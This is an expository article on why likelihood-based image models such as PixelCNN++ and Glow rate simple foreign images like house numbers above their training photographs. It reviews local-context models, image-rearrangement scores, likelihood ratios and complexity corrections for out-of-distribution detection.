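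A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how few bits a digit's shape may account for. In this example, a stroke crosses 20 rows, so its two sides give 40 places where an edge either continues straight down or shifts. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to continuing, each continuation takes 0.15 bits and each shift takes 3.3. With 32 continuations and eight shifts, tracing the stroke takes about 31 bits, or 0.4% of the roughly 7,300 that Glow needed for an average house-number image. Most of the remaining bits specify exact colour levels, which depend on texture and lighting.

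Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, observed this kind of prediction inside RealNVP, an earlier normalizing flow. Each layer of RealNVP hides half of the pixels in a checkerboard pattern and predicts them from the other half, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. A network trained on clothing filled in the hidden pixels of digits about as accurately as those of clothing. Its output raised the likelihood most in backgrounds and large patches of a single colour.

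They then made it harder for the layers to copy from neighbouring pixels by forcing the information through a narrow bottleneck. The flow trained on clothing now gave clothing higher likelihoods than digits. With faces and house numbers the ranking improved, but the house numbers still got slightly higher likelihoods. This supports the local explanation, although the bottleneck also blocked a second shortcut, in which one layer stores information about a pixel in other pixels for a later layer to recover.

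Replacing pixels with learned features helped more. Kirichenko and colleagues took 1,792 features per image from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and trained flows on them. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 features had an AUROC of 0.73 against SVHN. The flows trained on CelebA or SVHN features had AUROCs close to 1 against either of the other two datasets. There are still about half as many features as pixel values in a small colour image, so high dimensionality alone cannot explain why likelihoods computed from pixels fail. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* likewise reports that a diffusion model's likelihoods work better on learned features than on pixels.

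PixelCNN++ favours simple images even when most of its training photographs are complex. Lu and colleagues retrained it on only the tenth of CIFAR-10's training images with the lowest likelihoods, which were mostly busy and textured, and compared its ranking of unseen photographs with that of the model trained on the full set. The rank correlations were 0.91 and 0.98 at two different points in training, so simple images still ranked highest. The preference comes from training, because an untrained PixelCNN++ ranked the photographs almost independently of the trained one, with a correlation of 0.02. Training on a single complex photograph was not enough to produce it, as the correlation was only 0.13 and the ranking seemed to follow resemblance to that photograph.

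### Removing layers from the network

PixelCNN++ processes an image at several resolutions. Its outer layers work on the full 32 by 32 grid, and its inner layers work on coarser grids and connect distant parts of the image. Umapathi and colleagues added one level to the original design, so their grids had 32, 16, 8 and 4 positions per side. In the innermost layers, each position represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels. Shortcut connections link layers of the same resolution on either side of the network, so fine detail can bypass the coarser grids.

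They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, removed its layers from the inside outwards and measured how the likelihoods changed. Removing the 4-by-4 layers made almost no difference for house numbers but noticeably lowered the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs. Removing the 8-by-8 and 16-by-16 layers as well lowered the likelihoods of both much further. They kept the 32-by-32 layers because almost nothing of the network would remain without them, but cutting the shortcut at that resolution lowered the likelihoods by far the most. As the likelihoods fell, the prediction errors grew and the scales widened.

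The changes are given as fractions of each dataset's total change from removing all three inner levels, or from cutting all four shortcuts. The experiment therefore shows that the innermost layers account for a larger share of the loss on photographs than on house numbers, but not how many bits either share represents.

Removing layers from a trained network also gives the remaining layers inputs unlike those they received in training. Some of the large drop from cutting the outer shortcut may come from this disruption rather than from the loss of local information. The difference between photographs and house numbers is more reliable because the same altered network scored both. If the innermost layers were equally useful for all images, removing them should have caused similar proportional drops for both datasets.

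### Upside-down faces and road signs

The ablations suggested a way to find long-range structure without altering the network. Turning a photograph of a face upside down leaves most small patches of smooth skin, hair and edges looking much like those in an ordinary face, but it puts the mouth above the nose and the nose above the eyes. Since PixelCNN++ predicts from top to bottom, it has to predict the eyes after the mouth, which never happens in its training images.

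Umapathi and colleagues trained a model on CelebA and found that it assigned systematically lower likelihoods to inverted faces than to upright ones. When they tested the same model on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, it assigned almost identical likelihoods to upright and inverted signs. They interpret this to mean that the model had learned how faces are arranged, which does not help it predict traffic signs in either orientation.

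The traffic signs also help rule out the simpler explanation that the model reacts only to general shading. Light usually comes from above, so turning any photograph upside down changes its shading as well as its arrangement. If shading alone explained the result, inverted signs should have lost likelihood too. But many road signs are round or nearly symmetrical, so inversion may change them less than it changes a face.

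Symmetry did affect another of the team's experiments. A model trained on house numbers from SVHN gave upright and inverted ones similar likelihoods. An inverted 0, 1 or 8 looks much like the original, and an inverted 6 looks like a 9. When the researchers turned the house numbers by 90 degrees, the likelihoods fell clearly. If inverting an image leaves its likelihood unchanged, the image may be unlike the training data or it may be symmetrical, so a useful test needs more than one transformation.

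### Comparing an image with its rearranged copies

Umapathi and colleagues turned the comparison into a detection score. For an image x and a rearranged copy x′, the score is

log p(x) − log p(x′)

Both likelihoods come from the same model, so this method avoids training the second model that the background ratio requires. The copy contains the same pixel values and keeps most of the local patterns, so their contributions should largely cancel, leaving mainly the effect of the overall arrangement.

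Suppose a photograph of a horse takes 9,000 bits the right way up and 9,150 upside down, while a house number takes 7,000 and 7,010. Raw likelihood ranks the house number first because it takes 2,000 fewer bits. The score ranks the horse first, by 150 to 10. These numbers are invented, but the average score for real collections follows a similar logic. Let q be the source of the images and q′ the distribution of their rearranged copies. Anyone can reverse the rearrangement, so q and q′ have the same entropy, which cancels:

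average score = KL(q′ ‖ model) − KL(q ‖ model)

The model should be much closer to the upright training images than to their copies, so these images should score high. House numbers are far from the model in either form, so the two distances should differ less. As in the galaxy comparison, the subtraction removes the advantage of images that are easy to predict, but only on average.

Because a single rearrangement can fail on symmetrical images, the final scores add up the differences over a whole set of copies. There are two such sets:

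- "Stirring" uses seven copies: the image turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, its mirror image, and the mirror image turned by the same three angles.
- "Shaking" cuts the image into halves or quarters and moves every piece to a new place, which gives nine different copies.

The team introduced shaking because stirring had little effect on handwritten digits and letters, whose strokes are so simple that a good model predicts them about as well in one direction as in another.

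Images of pure noise cause a different problem. Their log-likelihoods are so negative that small relative fluctuations can swamp the score. The method therefore first filters on raw likelihood, classifying an image as an outlier if its log-likelihood is more than three median absolute deviations below the median of the training images. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the training images' log-likelihoods from their median. Without the filter, the AUROC of stirring against noise fell as low as 0.55 for greyscale images and 0.88 for colour ones.

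Stirring reached an AUROC of about 0.95 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, though the appendix gives 0.94 for this pair and 0.98 for clothing against digits. The filter cannot explain the high score on house numbers, because it catches only images with unusually low likelihoods and most house numbers have unusually high ones. Stirring raised the average AUROC by about 57% on colour images and 14% on greyscale ones compared with raw likelihood. Shaking raised it by about 47% and 14%.

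Stirring also changed the ranking within CIFAR-10. In the examples from one class, typical photographs scored among the highest, which had not been true with raw likelihood. However, colour strongly influenced which images scored lowest, so the score does not depend on arrangement alone.

The weakest of the 72 pairings was EMNIST against MNIST, where stirring reached only about 0.82. The EMNIST images used here are handwritten letters, and many look like digits: O and 0, I and 1, Z and 2, S and 5, B and 8. The model trained on letters predicted the pixels of digits much more accurately than those of clothing. The mistakes are understandable, since even a person could not reliably tell a handwritten O from a 0. They show that the score measures whether what a model has learned about arrangement applies to an image, not whether the image came from the training collection.

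Shaking did less well than stirring on CIFAR-10 and on LSUN, a collection of classroom photographs. Umapathi and colleagues suggest this is because the objects appear in many positions, so a cut through the middle may split the main object or miss it. They found some support for this in a test where using 16 small patches instead of halves or quarters lowered the AUROC by up to about 15%, especially on LSUN.

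Another possible explanation is that shaking, unlike stirring, creates seams between patches. Where two unrelated patches meet, the pixels just after the boundary no longer match their neighbours, so shaking also disturbs local structure. Swapping the top and bottom halves affects one row of 32 pixels, about 3% of the image, while cutting it into 16 patches creates six seams and affects about 18%. This lowers the likelihood of the shaken copies of both foreign and familiar images, and could blur the difference between them.

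### How much each model relies on neighbouring pixels

Umapathi and colleagues also tried stirring and shaking on Glow and on variational autoencoders. For Glow, the average AUROC on colour images rose by about 17% with stirring and 38% with shaking. For the autoencoders, it rose by 21% and 24%, but they needed extra corrections for contrast and for a bias in how reconstruction errors are measured. Taking the two methods together, the improvement was largest for PixelCNN++, followed by Glow and then the autoencoders.

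They suspected that the methods help most where a model relies most on neighbouring pixels. To test this, they took each pixel of every CIFAR-10 test image in turn, replaced the 3-by-3 patch around it with random values, and measured how far the log-likelihood fell. As a percentage of the original log-likelihood, the fall was largest for PixelCNN++, followed by Glow and then the autoencoder, which is also the order of the improvements.

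Three types of model are too few to establish a general relation, and they differ in many other ways. The test may also partly measure how narrow a model's predictions are. A random value greatly lowers the likelihood under the narrow curves that PixelCNN++ predicts in smooth areas. The likelihood falls less under a model with broader predictions, regardless of which pixels it uses to make them. Still, the result agrees with the ablations and with the reversal of Glow's ranking by faint noise, which also show that small local changes can have a large effect on likelihood.

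Umapathi and colleagues conclude that PixelCNN++ is highly sensitive to long-range dependencies, and that its likelihoods can detect foreign images once these dependencies are isolated. The inverted faces and the success of stirring are good evidence that the model learns such structure, but this structure accounts for only a small part of the total likelihood. The versions of PixelCNN++ that Salimans and colleagues restricted to 60 nearby pixels needed only about 460 to 580 more bits per CIFAR-10 photograph than the full model, which is roughly what the full model gains from all more distant pixels. Glow also has access to distant pixels, yet it still needed about 3,300 fewer bits per image for house numbers than for photographs.

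## A model that sees only neighbouring pixels

*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) measures how much distant pixels matter by training a network that never receives them, rather than by removing layers from a trained one. It tests the hypothesis that different image collections share local features, such as smooth patches and edges, and that these features dominate the likelihood. If both parts are true, a purely local model should predict images from other collections about as well as an unrestricted model does.

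### Twenty-four pixels of context

The restriction has a single setting, the horizon h. To predict a pixel, the model receives only the pixels up to h rows above it and up to h columns to either side, plus the h pixels to its left in the same row. That makes 2h(h + 1) pixels, which is 4 when h = 1, 24 when h = 3 and 60 when h = 5.

An ordinary PixelCNN stacks masked 3-by-3 layers, each of which extends the receptive field. Zhang and colleagues instead used one masked layer with filters 2h + 1 pixels wide, followed only by 1-by-1 convolutions. A 1-by-1 convolution combines only the features at one position, so adding more of them deepens the network without enlarging its receptive field.

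Images sampled from this model are consistent from one pixel to the next but show nothing recognisable. They can be any size, because the model describes only how a pixel depends on its surroundings. The group sampled a 100-by-100-pixel image from a model trained on 32-by-32 photographs.

The main experiment used a horizon of 3. The full model, included for comparison, was a PixelCNN with 3-by-3 filters in its later layers. The scores below are in bits per dimension. KMNIST is a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format as MNIST.

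| Training images | Test images | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

The full model needs 0.13 fewer bits per dimension than the local model to encode a CIFAR-10 photograph, or about 400 fewer bits across all 3,072 dimensions. Under the full model, house numbers need 0.99 fewer bits per dimension than photographs, or about 3,040 fewer per image. Distant context therefore favours the familiar photographs, but its contribution would have to be more than seven times as large to put them ahead. Under the local model, the gap grows to about 3,440 bits, because only the photographs need more bits without distant context. For clothing, the full model saves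 about 86 bits per image, while digits need about 1,000 fewer bits than clothing.

A model with a context seven pixels wide thus reproduces both reversals. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the networks differ in more than context size. In the greyscale experiment, the full network had five residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them) and the local network had one, so part of the 86 bits may come from depth.

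### Varying the horizon

Zhang and colleagues then trained local models on clothing with horizons from 1 to 5:

| Test images | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 4 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.17 | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| MNIST | 1.54 | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| KMNIST | 2.54 | 2.43 | 2.44 | 2.46 | 2.47 |

The reversal occurs even when the model sees only four neighbouring pixels (a horizon of 1). An average digit then takes almost 1,280 fewer bits than an average item of clothing. Widening the context to 12 pixels saves 188 bits per item of clothing, and widening it to 60 saves only 39 more.

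The scores on digits and Japanese characters are best at a horizon of 2 and then get slowly worse with each step up to 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with wider horizons learn patterns specific to clothing, which hurt their predictions on other images. The effect is small, at most about 30 bits per image. Individual steps of 0.01 or 0.02 could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for a decline at every step on both datasets. Models trained on CIFAR-10 did not show this decline. As their horizon grew from 2 to 5, their score on photographs improved from 3.38 to 3.25, and their score on house numbers improved from 2.21 to 2.15 and then levelled off.

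A horizon of 5 gives the same 60-pixel context that Salimans and colleagues used when they restricted PixelCNN++. Their networks scored between 3.07 and 3.11 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, while the simpler network here scored 3.25. Better use of the same 60 pixels therefore saved about 430 to 550 bits per photograph, at least as many as Zhang's full model saved by using pixels beyond the nearest 24.

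### The same local features in different collections

Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, had already gathered evidence for both parts of the hypothesis, mostly using Glow. They first measured the difference between each pixel and the mean of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, which requires no neural network. In CIFAR-10, SVHN and the general image collection 80 Million Tiny Images, these differences cluster around zero. SVHN has the sharpest peak because its images are the smoothest.

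They then built a crude likelihood for each image by adding up the log-frequencies of its pixel differences. Its rank correlation with the likelihoods from Glow was above 0.83. For small Glow models trained only on patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the correlation with full Glow was above 0.95. The full model may still have learned about larger structures. If smooth and busy images differ by thousands of bits and distant context adds only a few hundred, ranking images by local features alone will give nearly the same order.

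To separate local statistics from content, Schirrmeister and colleagues also combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the Fourier phases of another. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Their amplitudes determine how much coarse and fine variation the image has, and their phases determine where its edges lie. To a person, the mixture looks like the image that supplied the phases. But its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the other. Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny Images also ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96.

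Maximum likelihood does not require this outcome. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of foreign images, another density gives the training images exactly the same values and the foreign images values as high as one likes. The proof keeps the original density in tiny regions around the training images and moves all the remaining probability to regions around the foreign ones. Because the two densities have identical training scores, the training objective alone cannot determine how a model ranks foreign images; the ranking also depends on how the network generalises. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained flows to raise the likelihood of one collection while lowering that of another. These flows separated the two collections, so the networks can tell them apart, but ordinary training does not lead them to do so.

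Both groups attribute the outcome partly to architecture. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions with fully connected layers, which have no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. The AUROC for distinguishing clothing and digits rose from 0.15 to 0.81. Kirichenko and colleagues changed the order in which RealNVP hides and predicts parts of an image, so that information about a region had to pass through three layers before it could help predict the same region. Their model then gave clothing higher likelihoods than digits, although faces still scored slightly below house numbers.

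Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that the data matter more. Diffusion models also rely on a limited neighbourhood when they remove noise from a pixel. They found similar neighbourhoods in the best possible linear denoiser, which has no convolutional layers, and traced them to correlations between pixels in the training images.

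The two explanations are compatible. The data determine how useful neighbouring pixels are, and the architecture affects how easily a network learns to use them. Schirrmeister's fully connected Glow learned much less than the convolutional version, needing 4.8 bits per dimension on clothing instead of 2.9. It may have been better at detection only because it failed to learn the local rules that digits share with clothing. A fully connected network that matched the convolutional score would be a better test of whether architecture causes the reversal.

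### What distant pixels add

The difference between a full and a local model has an exact meaning when both are perfect. For pixel xᵢ, let Nᵢ be the earlier pixels within the horizon and Fᵢ the earlier pixels beyond it. A perfect full model predicts xᵢ with its true probability given Nᵢ and Fᵢ, and a perfect local model with its true probability given Nᵢ alone. The average number of bits that the full model saves on this pixel is

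E[log₂ p(xᵢ | Nᵢ, Fᵢ) − log₂ p(xᵢ | Nᵢ)] = H(xᵢ | Nᵢ) − H(xᵢ | Nᵢ, Fᵢ) = I(xᵢ; Fᵢ | Nᵢ)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the pixel, in bits, and I is the conditional mutual information: how much the distant pixels reveal about xᵢ once the near ones are known. By the chain rule, the total saving is the sum over all pixels:

average gap = Σᵢ I(xᵢ; Fᵢ | Nᵢ)

Each term is zero or positive, so on average a perfect full model does at least as well as a perfect local one on the source it describes.

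Conditioning on nearby pixels makes a large difference to how much information distant pixels add. *PixelPyramids* (Mahajan, 2021) measured mutual information in CelebA without this conditioning and found significant dependence even between distant pixels. The neighbours could already provide most of that information. Take a row of black and white pixels in which each one copies the pixel before it with a probability of 0.99. Two pixels 20 places apart agree 83% of the time, so one reveals about 0.35 bits about the other. But once the immediate neighbour is known, the distant pixel adds no information, because it affects the outcome only through the pixels in between.

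Distant context helps when the neighbouring pixels don't determine the next one. Suppose a post five pixels wide stands in front of a red door. In the door's top row, the first pixel to the right of the post has only post pixels within three places to its left. A local model with a horizon of 3 must spread its probability over many colours, while a full model can use the red on the other side of the post. One pixel later, the red is within the horizon, and in the next row there is also red directly above. The local model therefore predicts the colour worse than the full model at one or two pixels, and predicts the rest of the door almost as well.

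This example also suggests that some of the 400 bits have little to do with recognising objects. A colour or brightness level that reappears elsewhere in a photograph is also long-range information, and a network can use it without having learned anything about doors.

Real networks are imperfect, so the measured gap has two further terms:

measured gap = Σᵢ I(xᵢ; Fᵢ | Nᵢ) + e(local) − e(full)

Here e is the number of extra bits a network uses compared with a perfect model that has the same context. This error can be large for both models. PixelCNN++ scored 2.92 on CIFAR-10, so Zhang's full model, at 3.12, used at least about 600 more bits per photograph than necessary. The local model also used extra bits, though not necessarily the same number. The 400 bits could therefore overestimate or underestimate the information in distant pixels. They are a good estimate of how much this PixelCNN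 gained from those pixels, which is what matters for explaining this network's ranking. A future network that learned more about how animals and vehicles are built might gain much more.

On foreign images, even perfect models of the training source would not measure mutual information. When one subtracts the two models' average log-likelihoods, the entropy term in the formula from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) cancels, as in the galaxy comparison. For a foreign source q, this leaves

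average gap on q = KL(q ‖ local) − KL(q ‖ full)

The gap can be negative. For the clothing models it is about −8 bits on digits and −31 on Japanese characters, so what the full model learned about clothing made its predictions there slightly worse. A gap of zero on house numbers means that the long-range patterns learned from photographs neither helped nor hurt on average, to within about 30 bits of rounding error. House numbers still have long-range structure, since the top of a 7 is a good guide to where its stem will be.

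### Dividing the full model by the local one

If familiar images gain from distant context and foreign ones do not, the gain itself can serve as a detection score. Zhang and colleagues derive this score from a product of experts, a model that multiplies two probability distributions and rescales the result by a constant Z:

p(full) = p(local) × p(non-local) / Z

An image needs a fairly high probability under both experts to get a high probability under the product. Rearranging the formula shows that the non-local expert is proportional to p(full)/p(local). Z is the same for every image, so the logarithm of this ratio is enough to rank images.

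Pixels that both models predict equally well cancel in the ratio, as in Ren and colleagues' ratio, which here leaves the gain from distant context. This cancellation is the reason for treating the ratio as a measure of content. The formula alone is not enough, since almost any pair of models fits it. On average, the score is about 400 bits for CIFAR-10 photographs, 61 for faces and zero for house numbers.

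Zhang and colleagues tested four pairs, including Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The AUROCs were:

| Familiar against foreign images | Full likelihood | Full-to-local ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | 0.074 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST against Omniglot | 0.361 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.113 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.602 | 0.949 |

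The results for faces show that the ratio does more than cancel an unfair advantage. Li and colleagues point out that dividing by a second model increases the average separation only if that model gives foreign images the higher likelihood. The local model gives faces a lower likelihood than photographs, at 3.35 bits per dimension against 3.25. Dividing by it cuts the average separation from about 645 bits to 338, yet the AUROC rises from 0.602 to 0.949.

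The smaller average difference must be much easier to detect because the scores are less spread out. Some photographs are much busier than others, but this affects the full and local likelihoods almost equally, so the effect largely cancels in their ratio. If the score differences between random pairs of images are roughly bell-shaped, the AUROCs imply that their standard deviation fell from about 2,500 bits to about 210.

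Both models train on clean images, so this method doesn't need a noise rate, unlike Ren and colleagues' method, but it still requires choosing a horizon. If the horizon is very large, the two models become the same and the ratio is 1 for every image.

The ratio also rests on a more realistic assumption about outliers. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that likelihood alone is the best possible score if outliers are uniformly distributed. But images drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values look like static. Dividing by a local model amounts to assuming that outliers have natural textures and edges, but not arranged as they are in the training images. That assumption fits house numbers much better.

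The four pairs leave out the hardest cases. Zhang and colleagues excluded CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, because it shares some content with CIFAR-10. Schirrmeister and colleagues included it when they tested a related ratio, whose second model trains on Tiny Images instead of having a limited horizon. With PixelCNN++, this ratio raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.126 to 0.944. Against CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose only from 0.517 to 0.635, so the two collections of everyday objects remained hard to tell apart after the correction for shared features.

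Schirrmeister's results also show that the two models should have similar architectures. With Glow as the first model and PixelCNN++ as the second, the AUROC against SVHN was only 0.166. PixelCNN++ had a much larger advantage over Glow on the CIFAR photographs than on house numbers, so subtracting its log-likelihood from Glow's penalised the familiar images. Zhang's full and local models share most of their design, which reduces this problem.

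They also found a way to avoid the second model. Glow processes an image at three scales, and its likelihood is the sum of one contribution from each scale. Using only the contribution of the coarsest scale, a grid of 4 by 4 positions, gave an AUROC of 0.929 against SVHN, compared with 0.088 for the full likelihood. Across Glow models trained on different collections, this contribution had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood, so it depends much more on the training data.

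### A compressor of 2.75 megabytes

Giving high likelihoods to images unlike the training data spoils detection but helps compression, because a compressor has to handle such images too. Zhang and colleagues built NeLLoC (Neural Local Lossless Compressor) by combining their horizon-3 local model with arithmetic coding. They mixed a uniform distribution with a weight of 0.0001 into every prediction, which avoids numerical problems and ensures that any pixel value takes at most about 21 bits.

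The table compares it with two standard formats, PNG and FLIF, and with HiLLoC and L3C, two compressors based on autoencoders. The neural compressors were trained only on CIFAR-10. Scores are in bits per dimension.

| Compressor | Model size | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Full-size ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | none | 5.87 | 5.68 | 5.12 |
| FLIF | none | 4.19 | 2.93 | 3.51 |
| L3C | 19.11 MB | 3.39 | 3.17 | 4.88 |
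| HiLLoC | 156.4 MB | 3.32 | 2.29 | 3.42 |
| NeLLoC, smallest | 0.49 MB | 3.38 | 2.23 | 3.30 |
| NeLLoC, largest | 2.75 MB | 3.25 | 2.13 | 3.24 |

A network trained on 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 thumbnails compressed full-size ImageNet photographs, which average about 500 by 374 pixels, better than FLIF did. Training on ImageNet thumbnails instead gave a slightly worse result of 3.29. This is surprising if subject matter is important for compression, but less surprising if local smoothness matters more. Neighbouring pixels in a large photograph tend to be very similar, so the CIFAR-10 thumbnails may be better training data because they are blurrier than the ImageNet ones.

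In a slightly smaller version of the network, cutting each full-size photograph into 400 separate patches raised the average code length only from 3.25 to 3.34 bits per dimension. A decoder could then process all the patches at once.

The limited horizon also allows faster decoding with no loss of compression. A full autoregressive model has to decode pixels one at a time, but a local model can start decoding a row as soon as the row above is h + 1 pixels ahead. For a 32-by-32 image and a horizon of 3, this takes 156 steps instead of 1,024. Zhang, Townsend and colleagues (2022) used this ordering in *Parallel Neural Local Lossless Compression* to cut the decoding time for 1,024-by-1,024 images from 476 seconds to 73 on a laptop.

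Current image generators benefit from locality in a similar way. *Locality-Aware Parallel Decoding for Efficient Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) describes a method that generates several image tokens (the units from which such models build a picture) at once. It chooses tokens that depend little on one another, and needs 20 steps instead of 256 for a 256 by 256 pixel image, with no loss of quality on ImageNet.

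Local models can also help a network learn the global structure they miss. *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (2022) uses a local model as the decoder of a variational autoencoder. The decoder handles local detail, which leaves the autoencoder's short code to represent global features.

### When distant context matters

*Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides an image into a small patch A, a ring B around it and the remainder C. A denoiser that uses only A and B can remove noise added to A and restore the distribution of images to within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of I(A; C | B), the conditional mutual information between A and C given B. When this quantity shrinks exponentially as the ring widens, a small neighbourhood is enough for accurate denoising.

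On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they found that local denoisers work well when there is little noise or a lot of it. In a narrow range between these, distant pixels carry information that the ring does not, and small denoisers fail. The ring surrounds the patch, whereas an autoregressive model's near context lies only above and to the left. The sizes of the neighbourhoods are therefore not directly comparable.

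In *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in two large models, DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They limited how far away each part of the image could draw information from, and measured how much the model's output changed. The output changed most at about the same noise levels where a class label or text prompt made the most difference. Distant context thus mattered most while the model was determining what the picture would show. The restriction was only partial, because information could still travel across the image through several layers.

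Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, offer an explanation based on the assumption that the subject of a picture is a common cause of its distant parts. For example, an animal's species determines the pattern on both its head and its tail. Knowing the subject should then reduce the information that one part gives about the other. Under this assumption, they prove that local denoising fails only within the range in which the subject is being decided. The theorem also covers autoregressive models, but the experiments do not. In a pixel-by-pixel model, distant context might help most at the few pixels where the object's identity or layout is still undecided, which would fit the small total gain that Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh measured. Liu and colleagues warn that the information distant parts give about each other is very hard to estimate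 in high-dimensional data.

More context can also lead a model to memorise. *Exploring Image Generation via Mutually Exclusive Probability Spaces and Local Correlation Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a Local Dependence Hypothesis, which describes dependence within a limited radius, and tests autoregressive models with different observation ranges. An autoencoder first compresses each CIFAR-10 image into a 4-by-4 grid of binary codes, and the model predicts these codes rather than pixels. When its range covered the whole grid, the model often reproduced training images, while shorter ranges led to new images of lower quality.

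Copying produced better scores on the usual quality measure, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and the distance was 0.56 with the full range, 31.42 with a range of 5 and 67.13 with a range of 3. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh's pixel models show no comparable memorisation, since their scores on unseen clothing and photographs did not get worse as the horizon grew. Memorisation would be no better than local prediction for detection, because a model that assigned nearly all its probability to its training images would assign very little to new photographs from the same collection, and could reject them along with the house numbers.

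## Single-colour images and the correction for image complexity

A single-colour image is as simple as a picture can be, because every pixel repeats the first. If likelihood mostly measures simplicity, such images should score above everything else, whatever their colour. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà and colleagues used models trained on CIFAR-10 to score 12 image collections, one of which consisted of 40,000 generated images, each filled with a random colour. Under PixelCNN++, the single-colour images had the highest average likelihood. Handwritten characters, digits, clothing and house numbers followed, then the CIFAR-10 photographs, with random noise last. An average photograph took about nine times as many bits as an average single-colour image. In random pairings of a single-colour image with a photograph, the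 single-colour image had the higher likelihood 99.4% of the time.

They then reduced complexity in steps. Starting from random noise, they averaged the pixel values in blocks of 2 by 2, then 4 by 4, and so on up to the full 32 by 32, which leaves one uniform colour. The likelihood under Glow rose at every step, and the results for PixelCNN++ were similar.

Serrà and colleagues conclude that complexity plays a major role, since only the block size differs between the sets. But averaging also removes contrast. Random values between 0 and 255 have a standard deviation of about 74 levels, which falls to only 2.3 when 1,024 of them are averaged, so by the last step every image is nearly the same mid-grey. The experiment therefore can't show whether a bright red image would score as well as a grey one.

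### File length as a measure of complexity

The theoretical measure of an image's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute this in general, but any lossless compressor gives an upper limit, because the compressed file and the decompressor together form a program that produces the image. Serrà and colleagues estimated complexity as the compressed file's length in bits, without headers, divided by the number of pixel values. They tried PNG, JPEG2000 and the more modern FLIF.

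For the PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file length and negative log-likelihood was 0.96 with PNG and 0.94 with FLIF. For models trained on clothing, the correlations were between 0.75 and 0.78. These figures pool all the collections, and extreme images such as single colours and noise can make a correlation look stronger. But Lu and colleagues found in 2026 that the relation also holds among ordinary photographs. Within the CIFAR-10 test set, the rank correlation between PixelCNN++'s ranking and JPEG file length was 0.90. Replacing file length with a cruder measure, the total brightness difference between neighbouring pixels, gave a rank correlation of 0.55.

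Serrà and colleagues suggest that file length could almost replace likelihood as a detection score, with equally poor results. This is true for house numbers, where likelihood had an AUROC of 0.083 and file length 0.077, but less true for faces, where the figures were 0.624 and 0.414. Faces tended to compress into shorter files than CIFAR-10 photographs, yet the network predicted them less well. That discrepancy reflects what the network learned from its training images, and a correction for complexity can use it.

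### Subtracting the file length

The corrected score is the difference between the two lengths, in bits per dimension:

S(x) = [−log₂ p(x) − file length in bits] / D

A high S marks an image as foreign. The score is also a likelihood ratio. A file of n bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so a compressor defines its own probability p₀ for every image, and

S(x) = (1/D) log₂ [p₀(x) / p(x)]

Serrà and colleagues treat the compressor as a universal image model with no bias towards any particular subject. If the compressor and the network are equally plausible beforehand, D × S is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the compressor. A simple foreign image compresses to a short file, which cancels the advantage of its high likelihood. A familiar image should score low because the network, unlike the compressor, has learned about images of its kind.

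On this reading, one could classify an image as foreign whenever S is above zero, which Serrà and colleagues list as one way to use the score. Figures from Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh's compression experiments suggest that this rule would often fail. With their full PixelCNN and FLIF, the average S would be −1.07 for CIFAR-10 photographs and −0.80 for house numbers. The foreign house numbers correctly score higher, but both averages are negative because the network needs fewer bits than FLIF even for foreign images. The threshold therefore has to come from the scores of familiar images.

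The table gives the AUROCs for the PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10:

| Foreign images | Likelihood | S with PNG | S with JPEG2000 | S with FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.006 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.965 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.599 | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.870 |
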